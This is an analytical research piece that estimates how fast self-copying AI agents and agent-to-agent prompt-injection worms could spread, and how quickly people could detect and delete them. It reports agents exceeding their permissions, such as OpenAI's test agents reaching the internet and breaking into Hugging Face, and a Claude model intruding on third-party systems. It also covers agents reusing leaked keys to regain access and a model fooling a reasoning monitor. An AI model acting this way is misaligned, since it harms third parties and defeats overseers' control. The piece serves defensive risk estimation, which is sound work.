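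| Anthropic's projection for small devices | 0.10 to 0.35 | 2.9 to 10 days |

Critics have objected to nearly every condition under which researchers obtained such numbers. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, argued that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had explicit orders to spread, and the targets required no login. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School was more sympathetic and took the work as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. The critics dispute whether the results justify Anthropic's warning, but their objections also matter for estimating β, some much more than others.

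**Orders to spread.** All these agents were told to copy themselves, so their results are weak evidence about whether an agent would do so on its own initiative. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. But if somebody releases an agent in order to spread it, that agent will also have instructions to copy itself, so β needs no correction. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* regard criminals using such agents as the larger concern. Refusals would do little to stop them, because a user can reword the request or retrain an open-weight model to comply.

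**Help from the researchers' software.** In most of Palisade's chain experiments, the researchers' software also started the agent for each new hop. When the agent had to launch its successor itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, or 6% each, compared with ordinary first-hop rates of 19% and 13%. This suggests that the help inflates β by a factor of two or three, but with only three successes in total, it could easily be that the help doesn't inflate β at all.

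Anthropic's test did not require the agent to break into a machine, but other experiments suggest how much that step would lower its success rate. Opus 4.6 took over Palisade's server in 97% of its runs, excluding refusals, and Qwen3.6-27B in 58%. The Toronto worm's first two stages together succeeded about 42% of the time. Adding a break-in of similar difficulty would therefore divide Anthropic's success rate by between 1 and 2.5. Real devices could be much harder to break into, since the servers in Palisade's test had weaknesses by design.

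Palisade's targets had little monitoring, which mostly affects δ, the removal rate, and belongs in that estimate. It affects β, the copying rate, only where a defence would make a copying attempt fail, as a firewall or a limit on repeated requests might. The targets had no such defences, and the experiments give no basis for estimating how much difference they would make.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which agents had to copy themselves while an automated process kept shutting services down. This is closer to a test of R than of β, because its success rate already excludes copies that were shut down too early. Treating that rate as β and dividing it by the shutdown rate would count the shutdowns twice. The automated process also differs from human responders, who first have to notice that something is wrong.

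The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Transferring them takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, a common speed between data centres. It takes 2.6 hours at 100 megabits per second, and more than 13 hours at 20 megabits, a typical home upload speed. A slow connection could therefore make Palisade's rate several times lower. It would change the Toronto estimate less, because an attempt there already took around 15 hours. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from a public site instead of sending them from their own machine.

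Some conditions bias the estimates downwards. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or tailor their software to particular open-weight models, and each agent worked on one target at a time. Newer models would probably do better, judging by the improvement within the Opus series. The tests also left out agents that rent machines rather than break into them. A machine able to run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would need to earn roughly $25 to $50 a day to pay for one successor, on top of its own costs. AISI found that models were already good at dealing with computing providers, which makes renting more plausible than it would seem from the break-in experiments alone.

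Planted weaknesses are probably the largest upward bias in the estimate, though no experiment shows how large. All 33 hosts in the Toronto study had a weakness. If only one host in ten did, and a failed attempt took as long as a successful one, the copying rate β would fall from 0.58 to about 0.06 a day. People could then take up to 17 days on average to remove a copy and still keep R below 1.

Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors is likely to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. If an agent took two days to find each candidate as vulnerable as the ones in their test, the copying rate of Qwen3.6-27B would fall from about 9 a day to 0.16, and the break-even life would rise from 2.7 hours to about six days. Even cutting the 54 minutes per hop to zero would then raise the copying rate by less than 2%.

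## Measuring how instructions spread from agent to agent

Nobody deleted copies in the Toronto and Palisade experiments, so their results give a copying rate but no reproduction number. Researchers have calculated reproduction numbers for the spread of instructions between agents that are already running. An agent counts as infected for as long as it keeps the instructions. In the simplest case, the reproduction number, R, is the number of uninfected agents that an infected agent contacts before someone clears the instructions from it, multiplied by the chance that each contact infects the other agent.

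*Agent Smith* (2024) contains an early version of this calculation. Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents chatting in random pairs, with a manipulated image passing from one agent's memory to the next. In each round half the agents asked questions and half answered, and only a questioner could infect its partner, so an infected agent had a chance to infect someone every second round on average. If such a chat infects with probability p, and an infected agent recovers with probability g per round, then R = p/(2g). The image dies out if p is at most 2g. At p = 0.8, for example, at least 40% of infected agents would have to recover every round. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that achieves this.

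### Infections per contact

The most direct way to measure R is to infect one agent and count how many others it infects. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) did this with a false claim in groups of six agents. The first agent infected an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. A third of the neighbours adopted the claim in each case, so the averages differed only because the number of neighbours did.

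That third was a result of the experiment's design. Each agent had its own source with a stated reliability, and two of the six sources were less reliable than the false report. The model followed the stated figures in all 420 decisions, so the experiment shows how to count R but not how easily agents are misled in practice. An R above 1 also means little in such a small group. The first agent had five neighbours and exposed everyone at once, so the spread ended after one generation.

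In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested text that agents could accept or refuse. They first gave one member of a six-agent coding team a belief to spread, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI. The belief often reached the rest of the team, but mostly because the first agent messaged everyone directly. When it could message only one teammate, far fewer agents adopted the belief.

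To test whether later agents could keep the spread going, the researchers built chains of up to ten hops. In each meeting, two agents exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. At each hop, the researchers ran several meetings in parallel between newly infected agents and clean ones, and used the share of clean agents that became infected as the chance of infection per meeting.

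When the instructions were to carry out some action, the first agent infected its partner in 61% of meetings. Later agents did so in 55% of meetings if they had saved the instructions in the file that OpenClaw-style agents load at the start of every session, and in 17% if they had saved them elsewhere. Since 88% had used that file, the average for later agents was about 50%. The instructions would therefore spread if an infected agent met, on average, more than two clean agents before someone cleared it. An agent with one such meeting a day would infect 0.5 others a day, the same as the copying rate in the running example, so people would have to clear it within two days on average to stop the spread.

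This rate applies to text that an automated search had selected for its ability to spread, and it depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When the agents communicated through posts on an imitation social network, the same search found no text that spread successfully by itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread.

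The instructions often changed as they spread. One message originally praised American technology. Several agents later, it was about the kind of computer the agents ran on, and it was still spreading. An estimate of R should include altered versions that still cause agents to pass them on, but exclude agents that keep the idea and drop the instruction to spread it.

### The two reproduction numbers in AgentWorm

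The largest estimates come from *AgentWorm*, which uses R0 for two different quantities. It reports 2,250 trials on OpenClaw agents with five models. A trial succeeded if the target agent kept the instructions, carried out the action they contained after a restart, and passed them on. The success rate ranged from 40% to 84%, depending on the model.

The projection assumes that an infected agent contacts five others in each interaction cycle. Multiplying five by the success rate gives 2.00 to 4.20, which the graphs label R0. But these are new infections per cycle, and an agent stays infected for many cycles because the model also assumes that people clear only 5% of infections per cycle.

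To find R, the number of new infections per infected agent, the researchers convert the infection and clean-up figures to continuous rates. With 2.00 new infections per cycle and no clean-up, the number of infected agents triples every cycle, which corresponds to a rate of ln(1 + 2.00), or 1.10. Clearing 5% per cycle corresponds to a removal rate of −ln(0.95), or 0.051. Dividing the first rate by the second gives R = 21. With 4.20 new infections per cycle, R is 1.65/0.051, or 32. These results match the published range of 21 to 32.

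| Model | Success rate | New infections per cycle | R with 5% cleared per cycle | Share to clear per cycle for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.00 | 21 | 67% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 2.80 | 26 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 3.90 | 31 | 80% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 4.20 | 32 | 81% |

The last column follows from the same formula. If the number of infected agents triples in a cycle, people have to clear two thirds of them to return to the starting number. This works only if the clean-up also reaches agents infected during that cycle. If people find only older infections, each agent has already infected between two and four others before anyone can clear it, so no clearing rate is high enough to stop the growth.

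*AgentWorm* goes further than its calculation supports when it concludes that cleaning up more often can't prevent a large outbreak. The researchers tried clearing rates of 5% and 50% per cycle, and at 50% between 37% and 58% of agents remained infected. By their formula, a rate above 81% would end the spread with every model tested. Whether people could achieve that depends on the length of a cycle, which the model doesn't tie to hours or days. Clearing 81% of infections in a month may be feasible, but doing it in an hour probably isn't. The number of contacts matters just as much. With one contact per cycle instead of five, and the average success rate of 63%, clearing 50% gives an R of 0.7.

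The success rates come from the experiments, but the five contacts and the 5% are assumptions. An R of 21 to 32 reflects very slow clean-up as much as infectious text. The success rates are also for up to three attempts on each target, and were only 22% to 62% on the first attempt.

The definition of success lowers the estimate of R, because a trial counted as a failure if the agent passed the instructions on without carrying out the action. Kimi-K2.5 agents passed them on in 55% of trials, but only 40% of trials counted as successes. Using 55% would raise R from 21 to 26. When the researchers blocked the commands that the action required, the success rate fell to zero, but agents still passed the instructions on in 70% of trials. Monitoring only for harmful actions would have missed this spread.

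### Reading R from a transmission tree

*Share-Borne AI Virus* calculates R from records of who infected whom, without assuming a contact rate. The researchers simulated networks of 30 people, each with an AI assistant that had its own private memory. The assistants couldn't message one another, so instructions could spread only when one assistant wrote them into a document that another person's assistant then read. The researchers ran each of four models on each of three networks, and started each of the twelve runs with three tampered documents.

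The researchers assigned each infected assistant a parent: the source of the last document it had read before its infection that either came from an infected assistant or was one of the original three. In 23 of the 24 cases where they could check the document, it contained the instructions. R is the average number of children per infected assistant. Because clean assistants run out as the spread continues, the researchers calculated R separately for assistants infected in the first 15 time steps.

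The average number of successors, R, doesn't show how unequally agents spread the instructions. Epidemiologists describe this variation with the dispersion parameter, k. They usually model the number of successors with a negative binomial distribution that has mean R and variance R + R²/k. When k is small, most infected agents have no successors and a few have many. Estimates of k for SARS and COVID-19 lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. The constant-rate model used for the running example has k = 1.

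| Model | Assistants infected by step 15 | Early R | Approximate 95% range | R, steps 16–30 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19 | 1.32 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25 | 2.12 | 0.6 to 3.6 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30 | 1.57 | 0.9 to 2.3 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29 | 1.59 | 0.7 to 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The researchers plot bootstrap confidence intervals for R, obtained by resampling the data. The ranges in the table come from a rougher calculation, R ± 1.96√((R + R²/k)/n), where n is the number of assistants infected by step 15. By this calculation, none of the four models has an R clearly above 1 on its own. Together they have an R of 1.66, with a range of about 1.2 to 2.1. Even this range is probably too narrow, because assistants in the same run share a network. The figure for Kimi-K2.6 depends heavily on one assistant that infected 19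 others. Without it, R would be 1.4.

Inequality of this kind makes an outbreak more likely to die out at the same R. In the running example with R = 2, half of all lines started by a single founder die out. If k were 0.37, as for Kimi-K2.6, about 70% would die out, and if k were very large, only about 20% would. Uneven spread can therefore be falsely reassuring, because most introductions die out but the few that succeed can grow quickly.

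Over the twelve runs, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the infections. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, so people looking for infections could check widely read assistants first. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. Together with their successors, it accounted for 22 of the 30 infections.

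The median generation interval, from one infection to the next, was 10 time steps. This mostly reflects how often the schedule gave each assistant a task, and a step has no fixed length in hours. Because nobody reset any assistant in these runs, the intervals can still be used to estimate roughly what resets would achieve. Resetting every assistant 10 steps after its infection and withdrawing the documents it had written would have prevented about half of the infections and reduced the overall R from 1.66 to about 0.8. Waiting 16 steps would have prevented only a quarter and left R at about 1.2. Resetting assistants without withdrawing documents would have achieved less, because the next infected document can infect a reset assistant again.

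These values of R were also measured with help from a service run by the attacker, which restored the full wording of the instructions in each new document. In a smaller test with a different model and without the service, the instructions reached a second assistant in 30% of runs, compared with 57% to 93% in the main tests.

### Recovery with and without a reset

An agent may also abandon the instructions by itself. In the model by Wu and colleagues, self-correction and outside resets both end an infection, so their rates add up. If all agents are alike,

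R = λq/γ,

where λ is the number of other sessions per day that receive material from an infected one, q is the chance that a recipient adopts it, and γ is the combined recovery rate. With several models, R comes from a table of how often each infects each of the others.

Suppose λq is 0.5 a day, as in the running example, and agents left alone correct themselves after four days on average. R is then 2. If people also reset each infected agent once every four days on average, γ doubles and R falls to 1. Without self-correction, resets at the same rate would only bring R down to 2.

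So far there is little sign that agents reliably correct themselves. *AgentWorm* tested 90 infected agents and found the instructions still in place in all of them after five restarts. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that assistants kept theirs at a rate of almost 100% for up to 15 time steps. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw a different pattern in some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed instructions the researchers had planted in its files and warned the other agent about them. When the researchers added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the target agents' instructions, those agents became almost completely immune, and many persuaded the infected agent to clean its files. When agents do this, contact between them raises the recovery rate as well as the infection rate.

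Warnings worked less well against AgentWorm. The strongest one reduced its success rate from 65% to 37%. With five contacts per cycle, that lowers the clearing rate needed for R = 1 from 76% to 65%. The two studies used mostly different models and different text, so it's hard to tell why the results differ. One possible reason is that AgentWorm's instructions were in the same file as the warning, and the models gave both equal authority. Running the agents' tools in a temporary container, which discarded any changes to their files at the end of the session, did stop AgentWorm. None of the 50 user configurations the researchers examined had this turned on.

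The disagreement supports a warning from Wu and colleagues that R has to be estimated separately for each deployment. Their test covers only one step in this process. They gave models an unfinished piece of harmful work and told them to continue. Four models carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. If those figures were adoption rates, then at 40%, R would stay below 1 as long as an infected session passed its material to fewer than 2.5 others on average before recovering. At 95%, the limit would be about 1.05. But the figures may differ from adoption rates, because an agent can carry out an action without passing the material on, or fail to act because it ran out of time. The number of sessions an agent reaches also depends on how someone has connected them.

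### What carries over to copied weights

The methods carry over to self-copying agents better than the numbers do. Investigators who know which copy started which can build the same kind of tree, count successors and estimate both R and k. They would need to focus on early copies, started before open hosts run out, and wait until those copies have stopped, since a running copy may still start more. k is likely to be small here as well, because a copy that reaches a well-connected machine or a funded account can start many more copies than one that doesn't.

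Infection rates per contact for instructions don't carry over to agents that copy their own weights. These rates measure whether an agent accepts a piece of text, which has little to do with whether it can install a model on another machine. Text also loses detail as agents reword it. In AgentWorm, each hop succeeded 74% of the time when agents had to write the instructions out themselves, and up to 96% of the time when they passed on a fixed file. Copied weights are identical to the original, so they don't lose detail from one copy to the next.

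An agent that has been reset keeps its contacts and is usually as easy to infect as before. Unless someone also changes the agent or its permissions, people have to keep resetting agents until no source of the instructions is left. By contrast, deleting a copied agent removes the agent itself, and people can close the host so that no other copy can use it.

The comparison is probably weakest when it comes to finding the agents. An infected assistant has an owner who knows where it runs and may notice odd behavior, and a company that hosts many assistants can reset them all at once. A copy on a stolen machine has no such owner, and the machine's rightful owner may not know the copy is there. AgentWorm assumes that people clear 5% of infections per cycle, a figure meant to represent occasional checks by the agents' operators, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly people would find and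 delete hidden copies.

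## Estimating how fast people find and delete copies

In the running example, people have to remove copies within two days on average to keep R below 1. It is hard to say whether they could, because nobody has measured a removal rate for AI copies at large. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), no detection method has an established recall (the share of the agents present that it finds) against agents that keep moving between short-lived computing environments. An estimate has to combine figures for the separate steps of a removal, most of which come from incidents that only partly resemble an outbreak of copies.

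### From separate steps to a removal rate

To remove a copy, people have to notice it, locate its host, gain access to the host, delete the copy and confirm that it has gone. Noticing and locating make up the time to find, and gaining access and deleting make up the time to act. Gaining access requires both the right and the means to act on the host, which may belong to a stranger in another country. Confirmation doesn't lengthen the life of a copy that has stopped, but without it people may mistake a failed deletion for a successful one.

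Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If people have to start again from the beginning after each failure, removing a copy takes 1/s attempts on average, so

mean life = (time to find + time to act) / s.

Suppose finding a copy takes 10 days, trying to delete it takes another 2, and 80% of attempts succeed. A copy then lasts 12/0.8 = 15 days on average, so the removal rate δ is about 0.067 a day. If the copying rate β is 0.5 a day, each copy makes an average of 7.5 new copies before it is deleted.

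| Change to the example | Mean life | R at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 7.5 |
| Halve the time to act | 13.8 days | 6.9 |
| Every attempt succeeds | 12 days | 6 |
| Halve the time to find | 8.8 days | 4.4 |
| Find every copy at once | 2.5 days | 1.25 |

Finding takes up ten of the twelve days in each attempt, so speeding it up helps most. But even instant detection would leave R above 1, because acting would still take two days and fail one time in five. At that failure rate, finding and acting together would have to take less than 1.6 days to bring R below 1.

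A low chance of success can matter more than either delay. At 20%, the mean life would be 60 days and R would be 30. The formula slightly overestimates the mean life when people still know where a copy is after a failed attempt, because they then repeat only the action. In the example, this reduces the mean life to 10 + 2/0.8 = 12.5 days. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that treat every machine as disposable and resume on another, so people would have to find them again.

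Whether 15 days is too slow depends on the copying rate, β. If vulnerable hosts were as scarce as in the adjusted Toronto estimate, β would be about 0.06 a day, R would be 0.9, and the copies would die out. If β were 9 a day, as calculated from Palisade's tests, where every target was known and vulnerable, R would be 135.

Estimates of δ from real clean-up records have to include the copies still running. Suppose that 100 copies start on the same day, and that after 30 days people have deleted 80 of them, which ran for ten days on average. The other 20 have run for all 30 days. Together the copies have run for 1,400 days, so δ is 80/1,400, or 0.057 a day, and the mean life is about 17.5 days. Averaging only the deleted copies would give a mean life of only ten days. Nobody knows how many copies remain undiscovered, so estimates of δ from most records will be too high.

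### How long it takes to notice

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of people discovering what a large group of agents had been doing. The agents took unauthorised actions, but they were not self-sustaining copies. OpenAI had launched all of them for a cybersecurity test, and they would stop when their runs ended. The case therefore provides some evidence about how long people take to notice what agents are doing, but less about how long copies would survive.

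In August, OpenAI published an account with dates. The agents couldn't connect directly to the internet, but they could access an internal store of software packages, which they used as a message board and later as a way to reach the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | First known case of an agent leaving an unexpected file in the store | 91 |
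| 12 May | First post on the message board | 69 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; an internal team notices around this time | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised store offline | 15 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt store | 12 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 9 |
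| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker | 4 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and begins containment | 0 |

The time to notice could be nine days to three months, depending on which event counts as the start. In early press coverage, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* put the gap between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery at a week or more. The later account put the start months earlier. For a comparison with self-copying agents, 8 July is probably the fairest starting point, because from then on the agents were active outside the environment meant to contain them. Counting from that date, the time to notice was 12 days.

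People at OpenAI had noticed part of the problem much earlier. The responders who investigated the 27 June alert correctly traced it to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. They had the authority and the means to stop the test but advised that this wasn't necessary. When OpenAI dealt with the compromised store in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much it mattered. Treating the first alert as the end of the search would have underestimated the search time by more than three weeks.

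Noticing the attack and locating its source also fell to different organisations. Hugging Face knew by 16 July that somebody had broken in, and had already contacted the FBI, but it couldn't tell where the attack came from. OpenAI could stop the agents but didn't know they were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

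By then most of the attack was over, though no intervention had stopped it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators they identified. If the agents had been copying themselves, the attack might have continued after those runs ended.

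The independent evidence also ends before the response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the later dates come from OpenAI's own account.

Anthropic has described a much longer delay. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic identified the incident only in August, at least six months later. The company had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and found three, but that search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found this fourth case while assembling material for METR.

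Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. Even a detector that raised one false alarm per million transcripts would produce about 480 false alarms for the seven real runs.

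As at OpenAI, these were unauthorised actions, not spreading copies. In each run, a single instance worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. The January run had ended months before anyone found it, so the delay measures how long a record went unread. The delay is still informative because Anthropic had advantages that people searching for copies at large would lack. It owned all the records, and the model had not tried to hide what it did. A copy on a stolen machine might leave no transcript that investigators could read.

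Better monitoring would shorten these times on systems where it runs. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its three main incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, but those that review the reasoning afterwards missed the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Both companies tested monitors on incidents they already knew about, which probably makes the monitors look more effective than they are.

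### From finding a copy to stopping it

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six computing environments that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July they reported that everything running on that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version of the model, which had been running with little traffic. The shutdown therefore took three to nine days at a company that owned the machines and employed the people who ran them. At β = 0.5, a copy can make 1.5 more copies on average in the three days after people find it.

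People who find copies on machines that belong to others may not have the right to delete them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere once a self-copying population is running in open environments. Police and companies have faced the same difficulty with botnets, networks of hijacked machines that criminals control remotely.

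The takedown of Emotet, a botnet of Windows computers that criminals used to install other malware, took 29 months to prepare. Germany's federal criminal police opened an investigation in August 2018, and in January 2021 police forces from eight countries seized the servers that controlled the botnet. The seizure cut off the whole network within days. The United States Department of Justice put the number of computers infected over the previous ten months at more than 1.6 million. The machines that were still infected now connected to servers run by the police, who used the connection to send them a program that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April, three months after the seizure.

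In November 2021, less than ten months after the seizure, security researchers saw Emotet spreading again. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on new machines. The operation had removed almost all the running infections but left the means of starting new ones.

Owners of infected devices often can't remove the malware themselves. BadBox is malware that comes preinstalled on cheap Android devices, including TV boxes. In December 2024 Germany's information security agency had internet providers redirect the traffic of about 30,000 infected devices, which cut them off from the people controlling them. The malware stayed on the devices, in a part of the system that owners couldn't clean, so the agency advised them to disconnect the hardware. In July 2025 Google sued the operators of a successor, BadBox 2.0, which it said had infected more than ten million devices. The German action had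 evidently done little to reduce the worldwide total.

Botnets are in one respect easier to stop than self-copying agents, because an infected machine usually waits for commands and does little once police take over the servers that send them. Copies that carry their own weights don't depend on central servers, so people would have to disable every one, as Air and colleagues note. An operation like the one against Emotet could stop only the copies whose hosts investigators had found, and investigators might have to repeat the legal work in each country.

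Botnets may be harder to eliminate in another respect, because their human operators can rebuild after a takedown, as Emotet's did, whereas an agent acting alone would have to manage the recovery itself. The botnet cases are better evidence of how long the legal and practical steps take than of whether the spread would restart.

### Whether the deletion worked

The success chance s is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate because a failed deletion may go unnoticed, as in OpenAI's first clean-up. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised store offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over that day and the next it blocked the routes they had used. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and within 47 hours agents had found another way through it to the internet. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model came across signing keys that earlier agents had left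 in the store and used them to regain administrator access.

Two clean-ups, one that failed and a later one that mostly succeeded, are far too few to estimate s. But they suggest that the 80% in the example may be optimistic when agents can look for a new way in, even on systems their developer controls.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sets out four steps for responders after detection, which are to verify the incident, contain it, neutralise the threat and only then restore normal service. Containment stops a system from operating freely but may not delete it, so the system could start operating freely again if responders lift the restrictions before neutralising the threat. A contained copy counts as removed when calculating R only if it never gets out again, so an estimate of δ should use the date of confirmed removal. Counting every isolated machine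 as removed on the day of its isolation would make δ too high.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework, although both are crucial and verification is very hard. Verification may even be impossible in some settings. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a case where only a limited group of people has a dangerous model's weights. Authorities might be able to stop them from passing the weights on, but could hardly verify that none of them had already done so.

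### Who controls the hosts

METR has published two assessments of shutdown that seem to contradict each other. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR judged that if agents obtained their own computing power and avoided shutdown, it would be impractical for authorities to shut them down once they ran on hidden clusters of machines. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was more reassuring. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that report concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The report also concluded that they could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation, or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

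The 2026 judgement is based on access to internal models and information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR researcher David Rein also spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a model could evade its monitors. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) reports that Rein found many weaknesses and didn't expect the monitors to have a high chance of catching any particular rogue action. But a rogue model would have to take many actions to achieve much, and Rein estimated that it would be caught within a few days, or at most weeks. For example, if monitors caught 1% of suspicious actions and a model took 50 a day, they would catch it after two days on average.

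In the running example, a few days would still be too slow if people had to find each copy separately, because R is 1.5 at three days per copy. Inside a company, people usually don't have to find each copy separately. The company owns the machines, holds the billing records and access logs, and can cancel every job of a given kind, so finding one copy can lead to the deletion of all of them. People searching for copies on hidden clusters have none of these advantages. Finding one copy may not help them find the others, and they may have no authority over the machine it runs on.

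Both of METR's judgements can be right because the removal rate depends on who controls the hosts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centres as relatively straightforward, but says it is unclear whether shutting down a system spread across personal computers is technically feasible. Rented cloud machines probably fall in between, because the provider can switch off any of them within minutes but first has to work out which customers are copies.

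METR's reassuring finding also holds only for a limited time, because it depended partly on how badly the models of early 2026 planned and concealed their actions. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at distinguishing effective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring from ineffective ones. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

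The Hugging Face incident came two months after the report and is broadly consistent with it. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to connect its agents with the attack and begin containment. But METR's finding assumes an active investigation, and OpenAI had seen warning signs for almost eight weeks before it started an investigation that led to the agents being stopped.

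## What late detection does to the threshold

Late detection can mean that each copy runs for a long time before people stop it, or that the copies spread for a long time before anyone knows about them. How long each copy runs determines R, and so whether deletion can work at all. The time before discovery determines how many copies exist when people start deleting them.

### How long each copy lasts

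If people delete every copy at exactly age L, each copy makes βL new ones on average, so R = βL. With β = 0.5 a day, R reaches 1 when L is two days, the same break-even mean life as with a constant removal rate. As long as a copy's age doesn't affect how fast it copies itself, R is the copying rate times the mean life, however much individual lives vary.

The mean life of a copy can be much longer than the median. With a constant removal rate, half the copies are gone after 69% of the mean life. If half disappear within 1.9 days, the mean life is 2.7 days and R is about 1.4, though a team that looks only at the median might think it is just inside the limit.

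If people check each host every four days on a staggered rota, and every check finds any copy present, a copy that starts at a random moment runs for two days on average before the next check. Two days is the limit at β = 0.5, so the longest workable interval between checks is four days.

The variation in lives does affect speed. Wallinga and Lipsitch start from the fact that today's new copies all come from copies started earlier. If people delete every copy at age L, the copies running now are those started in the last L days. When the number started per day grows at rate r, the number running is (1 − e^(−rL))/r times today's number of starts. Each running copy starts β new ones a day, so

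r = β(1 − e^(−rL)).

If β = 0.5 and every copy lives exactly L = 4 days, r is about 0.40 a day. If lifetimes are instead exponentially distributed with the same mean, R is still 2 but r is only 0.25. After two weeks, a single founder has on average about 350 running descendants with fixed lifetimes and 33 with exponential ones.

This is consistent with Wallinga and Lipsitch's finding that, for a given R, growth is slower when generation intervals vary less, because they held the average interval constant, whereas here the average life is constant and the average interval changes. A copy makes its successors after two days on average if every copy lives exactly four days, but after four days on average if lives are exponentially distributed with the same mean, because a few long-lived copies then make many of the successors late in their lives.

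If an investigator saw growth of 0.40 a day, knew that copies lasted four days on average and assumed a constant removal rate, they would calculate an R of 2.6 instead of the correct value of 2.

### What counts as a symptom

Epidemiologists face the same problem when patients infect others before they feel ill. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked when isolating people with symptoms is enough to stop an outbreak. Their answer depends on R0, the reproduction number without control measures, and on θ, the share of infections that come from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. If isolation has an efficacy of ε, the reproduction number becomes

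R = R0(1 − ε + εθ).

Perfect isolation at the first symptom (ε = 1) still leaves a reproduction number of R0θ. It stops the epidemic only if θ is below 1/R0, meaning that a patient infects fewer than one other person, on average, before symptoms appear.

| Disease | R0 | θ | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | below 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | Isolation works if people also trace contacts |
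| Pandemic influenza | below 21 | 30% to 50% | Very difficult even with both measures |
| HIV | up to about 5 | above 80% | Both measures would have done little early on |

HIV spreads less readily than smallpox by these estimates but is much harder to control, because most transmission happens before noticeable symptoms appear. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, a 2026 review by Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, gives the same reason for the different outcomes of SARS and COVID-19. Health services contained SARS after about 800 deaths, while the COVID-19 virus still circulates, partly because people without symptoms cause a substantial share of infections.

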